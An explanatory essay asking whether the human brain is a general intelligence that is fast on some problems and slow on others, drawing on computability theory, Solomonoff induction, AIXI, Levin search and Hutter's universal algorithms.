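# Is the human brain a general intelligence that is fast on some problems and slow on others?

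## What the claim says, and the notions it needs

Most people recognise a friend's face at once but need pencil, paper and a minute or more to multiply 4,738 by 6,152, although the school method takes only sixteen one-digit multiplications and some addition. Alan Turing (1950), a founder of the theory of computation, wrote that a man who tried to pass for a machine would give himself away at once by "slowness and inaccuracy in arithmetic".

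Still, anyone who keeps at it gets 29,148,176. That suggests a view of the brain as a general intelligence that can learn or solve a wide range of problems, including ones evolution never prepared it for, but takes very different amounts of time on different kinds. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, holds a strong form of this view. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he argued that brains can run any program a computer can, and that every limit of human hardware is a limit of speed or memory, both of which people can extend with machines. He allowed that this leaves many problems out of reach in practice. Many travelling salesman problems (find the shortest round trip through a list of cities) would take anyone longer than the age of the universe to finish.

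### Four claims in one

Whoever accepts the view accepts four claims, and any one of them could fail while the others stand:

- On reach: people can in principle get to the answer to almost any computable problem.
- On method: they get there by something close to ideal induction, which theorists formalise as Solomonoff induction (prediction that weighs every program consistent with the data and gives shorter programs more weight) and, for an agent that also acts, as AIXI.
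- On speed: the time or the number of examples they need differs greatly from one class of problems to another.
- On definition: this profile, wide reach at very uneven speed, is what "human-level general intelligence" should mean.

A clerk with a complete rule book and endless paper could have the reach without the method. He could work out any answer the rules lead to, but he might still rely on bad habits when making his own guesses about the world. Conversely, a mind might weigh the evidence almost perfectly among the few hypotheses it can hold, but never form the one a given problem needs.

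The claim about speed is probably the least controversial of the four. It is also the least informative on its own, because a brain made entirely of special-purpose devices would be fast at the jobs those devices serve and slow at the rest. People recognize faces quickly and multiply slowly, which is consistent with either kind of brain. The claim about definition is a proposal about how to use words, so someone could accept all the facts about reach, method and speed and still prefer to define "general intelligence" by something other than the human profile.

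### Programs, and what they can compute

The exact meaning of "computable" comes from work Turing published in 1936. A Turing machine is an imaginary device with an endless tape of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. It has a head that reads one cell at a time, a finite number of internal states, and a table of rules, which is its program. Each rule specifies, for a given state and symbol, one action (write a symbol, or move one cell left or right) and the state to enter next.

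The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives a program of four rules that adds one to a number. Each number is written on the tape as a row of 1s, with one more 1 than the number so that zero leaves a mark too. The number 2 is therefore three 1s. The head starts on the leftmost 1 and moves right until it meets a 0, which it changes to a 1. It then moves left past the front of the block, steps right onto the first 1 and stops, because the program has no rule for the machine's current state. The tape now holds four 1s, which represent the number 3. This takes nine steps, and adding one to 1,000 by the same rules takes 2,005.

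Turing also described a universal machine, which can do the work of any other Turing machine once somebody writes that machine's table on its tape. An ordinary computer is a universal machine with a finite memory.

A problem is computable if some program gives the right answer to every instance of it. Some problems are not computable. For example, no Turing machine can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. There are also real numbers whose digits no program can write out. This is because all programs can be put in a numbered list, but there are too many real numbers to list that way.

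The definition sets no limit on time or tape, which matters for the claim about reach. Some computable functions need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe. A more ordinary example is the truth table, which tests whether a logical formula is always true by listing every combination of true and false for its parts. A formula with three parts needs eight rows, but one with thirty needs 1,073,741,824, and a person filling in one row a second without sleep would take about 34 years. The problem is computable and the person has a method that cannot fail, but nobody would ordinarily say that he can solve it.

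Turing modelled his machine on a human computer, which in his day meant a person employed to work through long calculations by fixed rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* quotes his remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber who keeps to strict discipline "is in effect a universal machine". This is the easiest support for the claim about reach. Anyone who can follow the four rules for adding one can follow any other table of rules, given enough paper and time.

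But it supports only the claim that people can carry out a program, and the methods Turing had in mind require, by definition, no insight or ingenuity from the person carrying them out. It doesn't show that people can find the program or understand its output. A commenter in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, an online discussion of Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*, wrote that with an infinite notebook and infinite time he could probably work out a value of the Ackermann function, which grows enormously fast, but couldn't tell himself any story about the result. So the claim about reach has a weak form (people can execute any program) and a strong form (people can find or learn any program), and only the strong form has much to do with intelligence.

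The converse question is whether a Turing machine could do everything that a brain does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nothing Turing proved settles it. The claim about reach does not depend on the answer, since it concerns only what brains can do with computable problems.

### Guessing beyond the evidence

Multiplication only requires carrying out a method. Learning from examples is different because the examples never logically force the answer. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that the Sun having risen every day so far does not imply that it will rise tomorrow. Yet life would be hard to manage without some confidence that it will. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some predictions to others that fit the data equally well.

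Ebtekar and colleagues give a small example in arithmetic that wraps round at 19, so that 19 counts as 0, 20 as 1 and so on. An unknown function takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The natural guess is that it also takes 0 to 0, on the rule "leave the number as it is". But the rule x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits all three observations, and it takes 0 to 9. Altogether 19¹⁶ functions fit, about 288 quintillion, and they are split equally among the 19 possible answers, so the preference for 0 comes from the person guessing and not from the observations.

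A prior is such a preference expressed in numbers, as the weight a learner gives each hypothesis before it sees the data. If the learner starts with equal weight on every function, each of the nineteen possible answers for the fourth case still has a probability of one in nineteen after the three observations. If it instead gives "leave the number as it is" a thousand times the weight of the cubic, the ratio is still a thousand to one afterwards, because both rules fit the data perfectly. Between those two rules, the learner will therefore favor the one that predicts 0 over the one that predicts 9.

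An inductive bias does not have to be a prior. A doctor who treats each new patient like the most similar patient she can remember has a strong inductive bias, although she never assigns a probability to any hypothesis.

The bias towards "leave the number as it is" looks like a preference for simplicity. The usual measure of simplicity is description length, the number of bits in the shortest program, in a given language, that produces an object. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a short description because one line of code can print them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list itself.

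Description length depends on the language used. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with the text of *Hamlet*, using a looser measure that counts any string leading the reader to the text. The longest such string is the play itself, word for word. A compressed file is shorter, provided the reader has the program that unpacks it, and a one-line download command is shorter still if the reader is a computer with an internet connection. The three words "Text of Hamlet" are enough for somebody who knows the play by heart. The reference machine is the universal computer or programming language in which one measures description length, and changing it can change which of two hypotheses is simpler.

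This also applies to people. A pattern that is short to describe for someone with the right background may be long for everyone else, so the claim that people prefer simple hypotheses has little content until we specify the language in which simplicity is measured.

### Problem classes and two kinds of speed

A problem class is a set of problems that share a stated property, such as their logical form, their size or the knowledge needed to solve them. Products of two four-digit numbers form a class defined by form and size, as do truth-table checks with thirty parts. The diagnosis of skin rashes is a class defined by the knowledge it takes. The property needs stating because it affects whether people count as fast or slow. People are slow at multiplying four-digit numbers, for example, but quick at the multiplication tables they learned at school. Machine-learning papers often use the phrase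 a little differently. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean the "target distribution", which also includes how often each problem turns up.

Speed is also ambiguous. It can mean the time a solver needs to reach an answer or, where data are the limit, the number of examples it needs before it gets answers right. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, has an example that separates the two, though it uses the example for another purpose. Alice and Beth have both moved to a new town. Alice memorises separate routes to the hardware store, the grocery and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on the routes she has memorised, because Beth has to stop and plan. But if both are sent to an address they have never visited, Alice needs new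 directions, that is, more data, while Beth needs only some time with the map. Which of them learns the town faster therefore depends on whether speed is measured by time or by the number of directions needed.

### Three things called "general"

People use "general" for a solver that already does many tasks, for one that can learn many tasks, and for one that is universal, meaning it can learn or solve anything computable given enough time, memory and data. A laptop can be general in one of these senses but not in another.

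A new laptop with only a programming language installed is universal in Turing's sense, apart from its finite memory. For any computable problem, some program would make it produce the answer. But it performs no useful task, and it will not learn one however long it is left on. If its owner installs a calculator, a chess program, a route planner and a tax form, it can do many tasks but still learns none. Showing it a thousand games of draughts would not bring it any closer to playing.

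If we then wipe all that and install a learning algorithm of the kind behind AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, the laptop can do nothing at first. With enough practice (and, realistically, much more hardware), the same kind of algorithm learns Go, chess and Atari video games, as *If Anyone Builds It* notes, whereas Deep Blue, the earlier chess computer, could not even play draughts. But the learning algorithm still could not learn to drive to the store and buy milk. So the ability to learn comes in degrees, and a solver can have a fair amount of it while still being far from able to learn everything.

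Universal hardware is not enough for the strong form of the claim about reach, because somebody else has to supply the laptop's programs. Deutsch himself told Patel that an ape's brain could in principle run a human mind, after intricate changes at the level of single neurons. If he is right, apes have universal hardware too, and the difference between them and people must lie in what the brain can learn.

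If Anyone Builds It treats people as general but not universal, and offers a rule of thumb for judging generality: "don't ask how much something knows. Ask how much it learns." By that test, a newborn child, who can do almost nothing, is more general than a laptop full of software. Goldfeder and colleagues find the same split in published definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), some of which are based on what a system can do out of the box and others on what it can learn to do. They also ask which tasks should count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do.

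The main alternative to the whole view is that the brain is a collection of specialised abilities that evolution tuned for survival in the physical world. On that account, the brain seems general to us only because we cannot see the problems outside its range.

Goldfeder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, defend this position. LeCun argued publicly about it with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Goldfeder and colleagues do not dispute the claim about speed or deny that people adapt superbly to some tasks, but they doubt that the brain is even roughly equivalent to a Turing machine. They add that it would not matter much if it were, because people have finite memory, time and attention and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. On their view, a problem that a person could solve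 only with unlimited paper and time does not count towards that person's generality.

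## The mathematical ideal of general induction

The claim about method compares people with a guesser that has the unlimited paper and time that Goldfeder and colleagues rule out. Ray Solomonoff described this guesser in 1964, and Marcus Hutter later extended the theory from guessing to acting. In *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide for non-specialists, Hutter lists the theory's ingredients, which include keeping every explanation that fits the data, giving simple ones more weight, and using Turing machines to define "simple" precisely.

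A learner needs the extra weight because, as the arithmetic that wraps round at 19 shows, it would learn nothing if it believed every explanation equally. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) makes the same point with a watch that reads one o'clock. It could be one o'clock, or it could be three o'clock and the watch is two hours slow.

### The recipe

Suppose the data arrive as a string of 0s and 1s, say a 1 for each day on which it rains. The reference machine reads a program, which is also a string of 0s and 1s, and prints an output that it cannot go back and change. Solomonoff induction then works as follows:

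1. Take every program the machine can run, and give a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so that each extra bit halves the weight.
2. Discard every program whose output contradicts the data so far.
3. Among the programs that remain, add up the weights of those that print 0 next, and do the same for those that print 1 next. The two totals give the odds for the next observation.
4. When the observation comes in, return to step 2.

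The weight 2^(−ℓ) is the chance of producing that program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. For a ten-bit program, it is one in 1,024. The weights add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another.

The table shows how the weights change in a toy machine with only four programs. It gives each program's share of the remaining weight after each observation in the sequence 0, 0, 1, 0.

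| Program | Output | Length | Weight | After 0 | After 00 | After 001 | After 0010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 000000… | 2 bits | 1/4 | 53% | 73% | out | out |
| B | 010101… | 3 bits | 1/8 | 27% | out | out | out |
| C | 001111… | 4 bits | 1/16 | 13% | 18% | 67% | out |
| D | 001001… | 5 bits | 1/32 | 7% | 9% | 33% | 100% |

All four programs print 0 first, so the first observation doesn't change their shares. The forecast for the second bit is 73% for a 0, because only B prints a 1 there. The second bit is a 0, which rules out B. The third bit is a 1, which had a forecast probability of only 27%, and it rules out A, the program with the largest share. C and D fit the data equally well, and C has twice D's share only because it is one bit shorter. The forecast therefore favours another 1, but the next bit is a 0.

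A real universal machine has infinitely many programs, and some longer program always prints 0010 and then does something else, so no program ever reaches 100% of the weight. Programs can also represent chance. The full version of the recipe multiplies each program's weight by the probability it gave to the observed bit, so a program that treats each bit as a fair coin toss loses half its weight at every observation, even though it never contradicts the data.

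### What the recipe guarantees

Log loss is a common way to score forecasts. A forecaster loses one bit for giving a probability of one half to what happened, two bits for giving it a quarter, and nothing for being certain of it. In the toy case, the mixture (the weighted combination of all the programs) lost 0, 0.4, 1.9 and 1.6 bits on its four forecasts, a total of 3.9. Program D on its own would have lost nothing, but the mixture's total loss was still less than D's length of 5 bits.

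This always happens. The probability that the mixture gives to any run of data is a sum, to which each program contributes its weight times the probability it gave to those data. A sum of positive numbers cannot be smaller than one of its terms. So the mixture's probability is at least 2^(−ℓ) times that of any program with ℓ bits, and a factor of 2^(−ℓ) costs ℓ bits of log loss. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, writes the result for any predictor i with starting weight w(i):

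total loss of the mixture − total loss of predictor i ≤ −log₂ w(i)

With Solomonoff's weights, the right-hand side is about the length of the predictor's program in bits. The bound holds against every computable predictor at once and on every sequence, however long, with no assumption about where the data come from.

This guarantee is less reassuring on short runs, and people often have to guess after a handful of examples. Suppose a perfect rain forecaster exists and its program takes 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte. Solomonoff induction will never fall more than about 8,000 bits behind it, even over a million years. But forecasting by coin toss loses one bit a day, so the bound alone would let Solomonoff induction do no better than the coin for the first 22 years. In *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Hutter (2001) calls a similar bound, which Solomonoff had proved, the key result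 that justifies the method "for long sequences of low complexity".

### Why nobody can carry it out

A person who tried to follow the recipe would be unable to finish step 2. Some programs run forever without printing the next bit, and no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop, so she could not always distinguish these programs from slow ones. She could run all the programs for longer and longer and watch the total weights rise, but she would never know how much more they would rise.

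No cleverer method avoids this limit, because every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. The philosopher Hilary Putnam found the argument in 1963, and Sterkenburg gives a short version of it. For any computable predictor, one can write a program that runs it at each step and outputs a bit to which it assigns a probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence is computable because a program generates it, yet the predictor loses at least one bit at every step and never learns the pattern. Ebtekar and colleagues add that one could give the predictor this sequence as an extra hypothesis, but the same construction would then produce a new sequence that defeats the improved predictor.

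Putnam's argument also applies to people if some program could compute their guesses. For each person, there would then be a computable sequence that they could never learn to predict, even with unlimited time. This is an exception to the claim about reach, but probably a harmless one, because the obvious program for generating that sequence would include a working model of the person's brain.

The brain could still approximate the ideal. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) works out how much of the guarantee an approximation keeps. If the approximation's extra log loss is η on average over environments (sources of data), weighted by each environment's weight in the ideal, then its average extra error is also of the order of η. But in a single environment with a description length of K bits, the extra error can be of the order of η × 2^K, which doubles with each additional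 bit.

An approximation can fail badly in rare cases with little effect on its average performance. Suppose the mixture gives some opening sequence of 0s and 1s a probability of about one in a million. If we replace the next 10,000 predictions after that opening with coin tosses, the average loss rises by no more than about a hundredth of a bit. But in an environment that always begins that way, the predictor guesses at random 10,000 times in a row. So even if people guess almost ideally in common situations, they may still guess very badly in a rare one.

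### From guessing to acting

To cover problems in which actions affect what happens next, as well as pure prediction problems such as weather forecasting, theorists describe an agent that takes turns with its environment. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well things are going. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate this with a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if he is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the money is the reward. With fair coins he should always guess one head, but if two heads keep coming up he should switch to guessing two.

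Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as the ideal player of every such game. AIXI considers every program that could be generating its observations and rewards, gives shorter programs more weight, and drops those that contradict the history so far. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward under the remaining programs, including the rewards that later actions could bring.

Legg and Hutter turned the same idea into a measure. Informally, they define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formula is:

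Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, described as a rule that gives its next action (or the odds of each action) for every possible history.
- μ is an environment, described as a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after every possible history.
- E is the set of all computable environments in which the rewards never add up to more than 1.
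- K(μ) is the description length of the environment on the reference machine, so 2^(−K(μ)) is its weight. An environment of 10 bits counts as much as 1,024 environments of 20 bits.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter argue that Deep Blue scores very low by this measure because it does well only in chess, which has a small weight. A very simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards would score higher. AIXI gets the highest possible score when it uses the same reference machine as the measure. Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because description length is uncomputable. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that this makes a practical test hard to build, which also makes it hard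 to test people.

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski object to the weights, writing that they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real than complex ones. Legg and Hutter defend the weights by arguing that some weighting is unavoidable, since nobody can spread equal weight over infinitely many environments, and that intelligence tests already reward a preference for simple rules. When a test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, for example, the accepted answer is 10, although a more complicated formula gives 58. This defence may be a good account of what people mean by intelligence, but it doesn't show that simpler environments are more likely to be real.

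### The choice of reference machine

The weights depend on the reference machine, which could be any universal computer. The usual reply to this dependence is the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can run a translator for any other, so switching machines adds at most the length of the translator to every description. Legg and Hutter expect the translator to be short for reasonable machines.

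*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) shows how much Solomonoff induction's predictions can depend on the choice of machine, which the theory doesn't specify. After a run of ten 0s, most people would bet on another 0. In Python, the program that prints 0s forever is shorter than one that prints ten 0s and then only 1s. But somebody could design a machine whose basic operations make the second program shorter, and on that "gruesome" machine Solomonoff induction predicts a 1.

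Defenders answer that the machines' predictions converge as the data accumulate. Others answer the complaint that the ideal is uncomputable by pointing to computable approximations. Neth argues that these two replies conflict. Different computable approximations do not always converge, so apparently no standard can be both usable and certain to lead everybody to agree eventually.

The trouble is much worse for an agent that acts. Jan Leike and Hutter proved several negative results in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), one of which uses what they call the dogmatic prior. For any computable routine, however silly, there is an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent keeps to the routine, and pays zero reward forever after the first departure. On some reference machines, this environment has, say, 99% of the weight. AIXI will then stick to the routine as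 long as it expects more than about 1% of the maximum reward from doing so, because it assigns 99% probability to never being rewarded again if it leaves.

More experience does not help, because following the routine never tests the threat. A person convinced that leaving his village would kill him is in much the same position. A predictor on a badly chosen machine is better off, because it learns the right answer whatever it guesses. In this example, the translator that runs the ordinary machine's programs on the dogmatic one is only about seven bits long, so a short translator does not guarantee that agents using the two machines will behave similarly.

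Leike and Hutter prove that, whichever machine defines the measure, an AIXI built on some other machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Conversely, for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, some machine defines a measure on which that policy scores close to the maximum. They also show that an older optimality claim, that AIXI is Pareto optimal, is trivial. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Every policy meets this condition, because for each policy there are environments that reward exactly what it does. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, from taking any action.

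These machines can fairly be called contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. They describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because the calculation has no stable solution. Extra exploration works better. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), an agent can reduce the problem with Thompson sampling, a method in which it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts as if it were true. However, Leike and Hutter note that one agent with a guarantee that holds on any machine has to explore by trying actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

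### Doubts about the gold standard

Rathmanner and Hutter recommend Solomonoff induction as a gold standard for reasoning from evidence. Sterkenburg doubts that it is universal even in theory. Its guarantee covers computable predictors and computable data sources, but that the world is computable is itself an assumption. He quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who says that as far as he knows, nature is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are".

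People can use only computable methods, and by Putnam's argument the ideal is not one of them. This is a problem even for the weaker claim that the ideal does about as well as any method people could actually use. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) summarises earlier work by Sterkenburg, who also argues that the computable approximations depend on the computer used, which further weakens the case for simplicity.

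Ebtekar and colleagues also count the philosopher Daniel Herrmann among the critics. His *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor: Probably Approximately Incorrect* (2020) criticises a separate defence of simplicity, from statistical learning theory. The ideal could therefore hold even if he is right, but it would have one fewer independent argument supporting it. Ebtekar and colleagues keep the ideal but replace absolute simplicity with simplicity relative to a learner's background information.

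These doubts seem to me to damage the ideal as a rule for how everyone ought to reason more than as a yardstick.

### What a comparison with the brain can use

This standard measures how well a learner uses data. An experiment could reasonably compare how many examples people and an ideal learner need to get a pattern right when both start from the same hypotheses. The bound also suggests that people should need more examples for patterns whose shortest description is long.

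Any such comparison must use a description language chosen in advance. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that every prior is a preference for simplicity in some language, because one can always design a code that gives the shortest descriptions to whatever the learner already finds likely. An experimenter who chose the language after seeing people's guesses could therefore make almost any pattern of guesses look ideal.

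The ideal cannot explain why some problems take longer than others. It runs every program to the end without using any time or other resources, so it would multiply 4,738 by 6,152, or fill in a truth table with a billion rows, as readily as it would recognise a face. Legg and Hutter say that an intelligent agent learns quickly, but their formula measures speed in turns, not seconds. An agent that thinks for a century before each move therefore gets the same score as one that makes the same moves immediately.

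## Why a general solver is fast on some problems and slow on others

A real solver spends time on every program it tries, so it needs a rule for how much time to give each one. The computer scientist Leonid Levin published such a rule in 1973. His search gives each program a share of the running time proportional to its weight. A program with a weight of one in a thousand gets a thousandth of the time, so it takes a thousand times as long to finish as it would alone.

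### Levin's universal search

The method suits problems whose answers are easy to check. Finding two four-digit numbers whose product is 29,148,176 takes some work, for example, but checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives a version for a computer that runs one program at a time:

1. Set a time budget T for the round, starting with two steps.
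2. Run each program of ℓ bits for at most T × 2^(−ℓ) steps, shortest programs first, and check whatever it prints.
3. If an answer passes the check, stop. Otherwise double T and go back to step 2.

The shares 2^(−ℓ) are Solomonoff's weights, which add up to at most 1, so a round takes at most T steps. Programs that would run forever don't hold up the solver, because it stops each one when its share of the round runs out.

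Suppose a program with weight P solves the problem in t steps, including the check. It finishes in the first round in which its share of the budget, T × P, reaches t, so T must be at least t/P. Because the budgets double, the earlier rounds together take less time than the last one. Chedid puts the total below 2t/P, which is right if the last budget is exactly t/P. But doubling can overshoot to nearly 2t/P, so a safe bound is 4t/P. This extra factor of two hardly matters, because 1/P is usually far larger.

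In *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011), Solomonoff calls the ratio t/P the conceptual jump size. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, calls a search bias-optimal if it never spends more time on a candidate than the candidate's probability times the total search time. ("Bias" here means the weights the searcher starts with.) Levin's search comes within a small factor of this. No schedule could give every candidate more than its share, since the shares already add up to the total search time.

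The table shows the search times for a solution that takes one millisecond to run and check.

| Length of the solution | Weight | Search time, t/P |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1 in 1,024 | about 1 second |
| 20 bits | 1 in a million | about 17 minutes |
| 30 bits | 1 in a billion | about 12 days |
| 40 bits | 1 in a trillion | about 35 years |

Suppose evolution or experience changes the weights so that the solution's code shrinks from 40 bits to 10. The same program still runs for a millisecond, but the search for it takes a second instead of 35 years.

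The extra weight has to come from other programs, whose codes get longer. One such change, which takes a thousandth of the weight from every other program, makes the other searches only about 0.1% longer. But at most 1,024 programs can have a weight of 1 in 1,024, and there are about 1.1 trillion strings of 40 bits, so no prior can let the solver find more than about one in a billion of them within a second. A prior that gave 1,024 programs this weight would leave none for any others, and the solver would no longer be universal.

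Leaving aside the limits of human memory, the brain is a general solver with uneven speed if it gives some weight to every program and finds solutions in a time that grows roughly as t/P, where t is the solving program's running time and P is its weight. Any weight above zero is enough for the brain to find the program eventually, and a larger weight shortens the search. The claim requires only that solution times behave as if neurons worked through a list of programs, not that they literally do.

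A problem can have a large t/P because its solution is slow to run or unlikely to come up. Someone who knows long multiplication already has a program for 4,738 × 6,152 and spends all the time running it. A riddle's answer usually takes a second to check once somebody thinks of it, so nearly all the time goes on the search. Practice that makes the right idea more likely should therefore help a lot with riddles, whereas practice can help with multiplication only by supplying a faster method or making each step faster.

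Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which describes AIXI, gives an extreme example of a slow program. RSA, a widely used cipher, has a public key that is the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who finds the primes can read the messages. A program that searches for the primes and then decrypts the messages is short, so AIXI would need very little data to learn how to decrypt them. But no practical amount of computing time is enough for that program to finish.

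### How earlier solutions speed up later ones

Solomonoff argued in 1985, as Chedid recounts, that machines will not match human problem solving if they start from scratch each time, because people rely on solutions they already have. If a new solution can use stored ones, its code needs only a short reference to each. Someone who knows the multiplication tables and column addition needs few further instructions for long multiplication. Each bit cut from the code halves the search time, so cutting 20 bits makes the search about a million times faster.

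Schmidhuber tested a version of this idea on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks. A short recursive program solves the puzzle for any number of disks. It moves all but the largest disk to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg, then moves the others on top of it.

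Schmidhuber's system searched among programs built from about 70 basic instructions. In a week on a personal computer, it couldn't solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for more than three disks. He then trained it on an apparently unrelated task, writing n 1s followed by n 2s. After about 0.3 days, it found a recursive program that worked for any n. Two or three days later, it found a program that solved the Towers of Hanoi for every number of disks up to 30.

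The second program began with three instructions that made the parts used in the first program more probable. This raised the probability of the whole solution from 4.5 × 10^(−14) to 9.3 × 10^(−11), equivalent to shortening it by about 11 bits. Schmidhuber estimates that this made the search roughly 1,000 times faster, and that it would otherwise have taken several years.

Schmidhuber helped the system considerably by supplying five instructions designed for the two tasks and raising the probability of several others by hand. Earlier solutions did not always help, since the smaller cases the system had already solved were of no use in finding the first recursive program. Schmidhuber also warns that changing the weights after one problem can slow the search on the next.

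He calculates that if the language contained only the seven instructions that the Hanoi solution needs, the solution would have a probability of 1.2 × 10^(−6), about 13,000 times higher than after the training. The system could then skip the easier task, but the language would no longer be universal. No choice of weights makes the finished program run faster, and the 30-disk puzzle alone took 33 billion steps.

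In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) prove a general limit on how much experience can speed up a solver. For problems with a reliable check, the logarithm of the largest possible speed-up equals the information that past data share with the solution, so each shared bit can halve the search time. The complexity of the process that generated the data also limits the speed-up. If a 20-bit program describes the process that generated everything a learner has seen, no amount of that experience can make the learner more than about a million times faster.

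They also point out that if it didn't matter how long a solver took, it would have no reason to learn. It could prove any provable theorem by checking possible proofs one by one until it found a valid one, without ever studying mathematics. So for problems with checkable answers, learning can improve only speed. Their result does not cover problems such as weather forecasting, where nobody can check an answer in advance and the number of examples may limit how well a solver does.

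### A universal algorithm with a factor of five

Levin's search does not help when checking an answer takes about as long as finding one. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives an algorithm that avoids this difficulty by looking for proofs instead of checking answers. It needs a formal specification of the problem, and then divides its time among three jobs:

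- It spends 10% on listing all possible proofs and keeping those that show that some program solves the problem within a stated time limit.
- Another 10% goes on calculating what those limits come to for the input at hand.
- The remaining 80% goes on running whichever program has the lowest limit so far.

For any program that provably solves the problem, Hutter shows that the total time on an input x is at most

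5 × t(x) + d × s(x) + c

Here t(x) is the program's proven time limit, s(x) is the time it takes to calculate that limit, and c and d are constants that do not depend on x. When the limit is quick to calculate, the last two terms matter less as inputs grow. For large enough inputs, the algorithm is then at most about five times slower than the best program with a proven time limit, even if nobody has discovered that program.

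In practice, no input is "large enough". The constant c is about 40 × 2^(L+1) multiplied by the time it takes to check a proof, where L is the length of the relevant proof in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, which is about two lines of text, 40 × 2^(L+1) has 303 digits. The algorithm has to do this work only once if it remembers the proofs it has found, but it would never finish. Chedid proposes a variant that supposedly has no such constant. However, his calculation assumes that the search stops within the fast program's own time limit, whereas the variant does not consider a proof of L bits until its budget reaches 2^L steps.

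Hutter presents his result partly as a warning against ignoring constants. He notes that programmers did not use a well-known fast method for multiplying large tables of numbers, because its constant made it slower than the ordinary method at every practical size. Schmidhuber compares ignoring constants to telling the last runner in an Olympic 100-metre final that he was only a constant factor slower than the winner. He also quotes Levin: "Only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite." Schmidhuber estimates that a computer with the mass of the Sun, working at the physical limit, might find an extra 200-bit program that runs for 10^20 steps in a minute, but would still fail to find 300-bit programs with the same running time for centuries.

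This matters for the claim about the brain because theorists often compare algorithms only by how their running time grows with input size. By that standard, Levin's search matches the best specialised method on every class of checkable problems, so it has no particular weaknesses. It is slower than those methods only by a constant factor, which varies between classes of problems and depends on the prior.

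### Does AIXItl show that the brain is narrow?

AIXItl is Hutter's attempt to make AIXI computable. At each turn, it runs every program of up to l bits for at most t steps. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its expected future reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. To stop programs from winning with inflated estimates, Hutter admits only those with a proof, below some fixed length, that they never overestimate. AIXItl finds these proofs by checking all strings of that length before its first turn.

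A commenter used this agent to argue that the human brain "must be a narrow intelligence" in the discussion under *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument goes like this:

1. Hutter proved that AIXItl does at least as well at general problem solving as the provably best agent with the same limits on time and length.
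2. The brain also works within some limits on time and length, so AIXItl with those limits does at least as well as the brain.
3. It is very unlikely that the brain does exactly as well, so AIXItl does better.
4. An agent that does worse than another at general problem solving is narrow.
5. Therefore, the brain is narrow.

The step from Hutter's theorem to the brain fails because AIXItl admits only programs with a short proof that they never overestimate their future reward. The theorem guarantees that AIXItl's estimate is at least as high as that of any admitted program. But there is no reason to think that a short proof exists for a program that behaves exactly as some person does. Such a program could be admitted if it were changed to always estimate zero, but then any program with a provable estimate slightly above zero would outrank it, even if that program's actions were much worse.

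Hutter lists this limitation himself, accepting that some programs may act well within a reasonable time but take unreasonably long to justify their actions. He doubts that, beyond a certain complexity, making good decisions can be completely separated from justifying them, though he adds that the justification might not translate into a provable estimate of reward. People often make good decisions for reasons they could explain to a friend, but those reasons fall far short of a formal proof.

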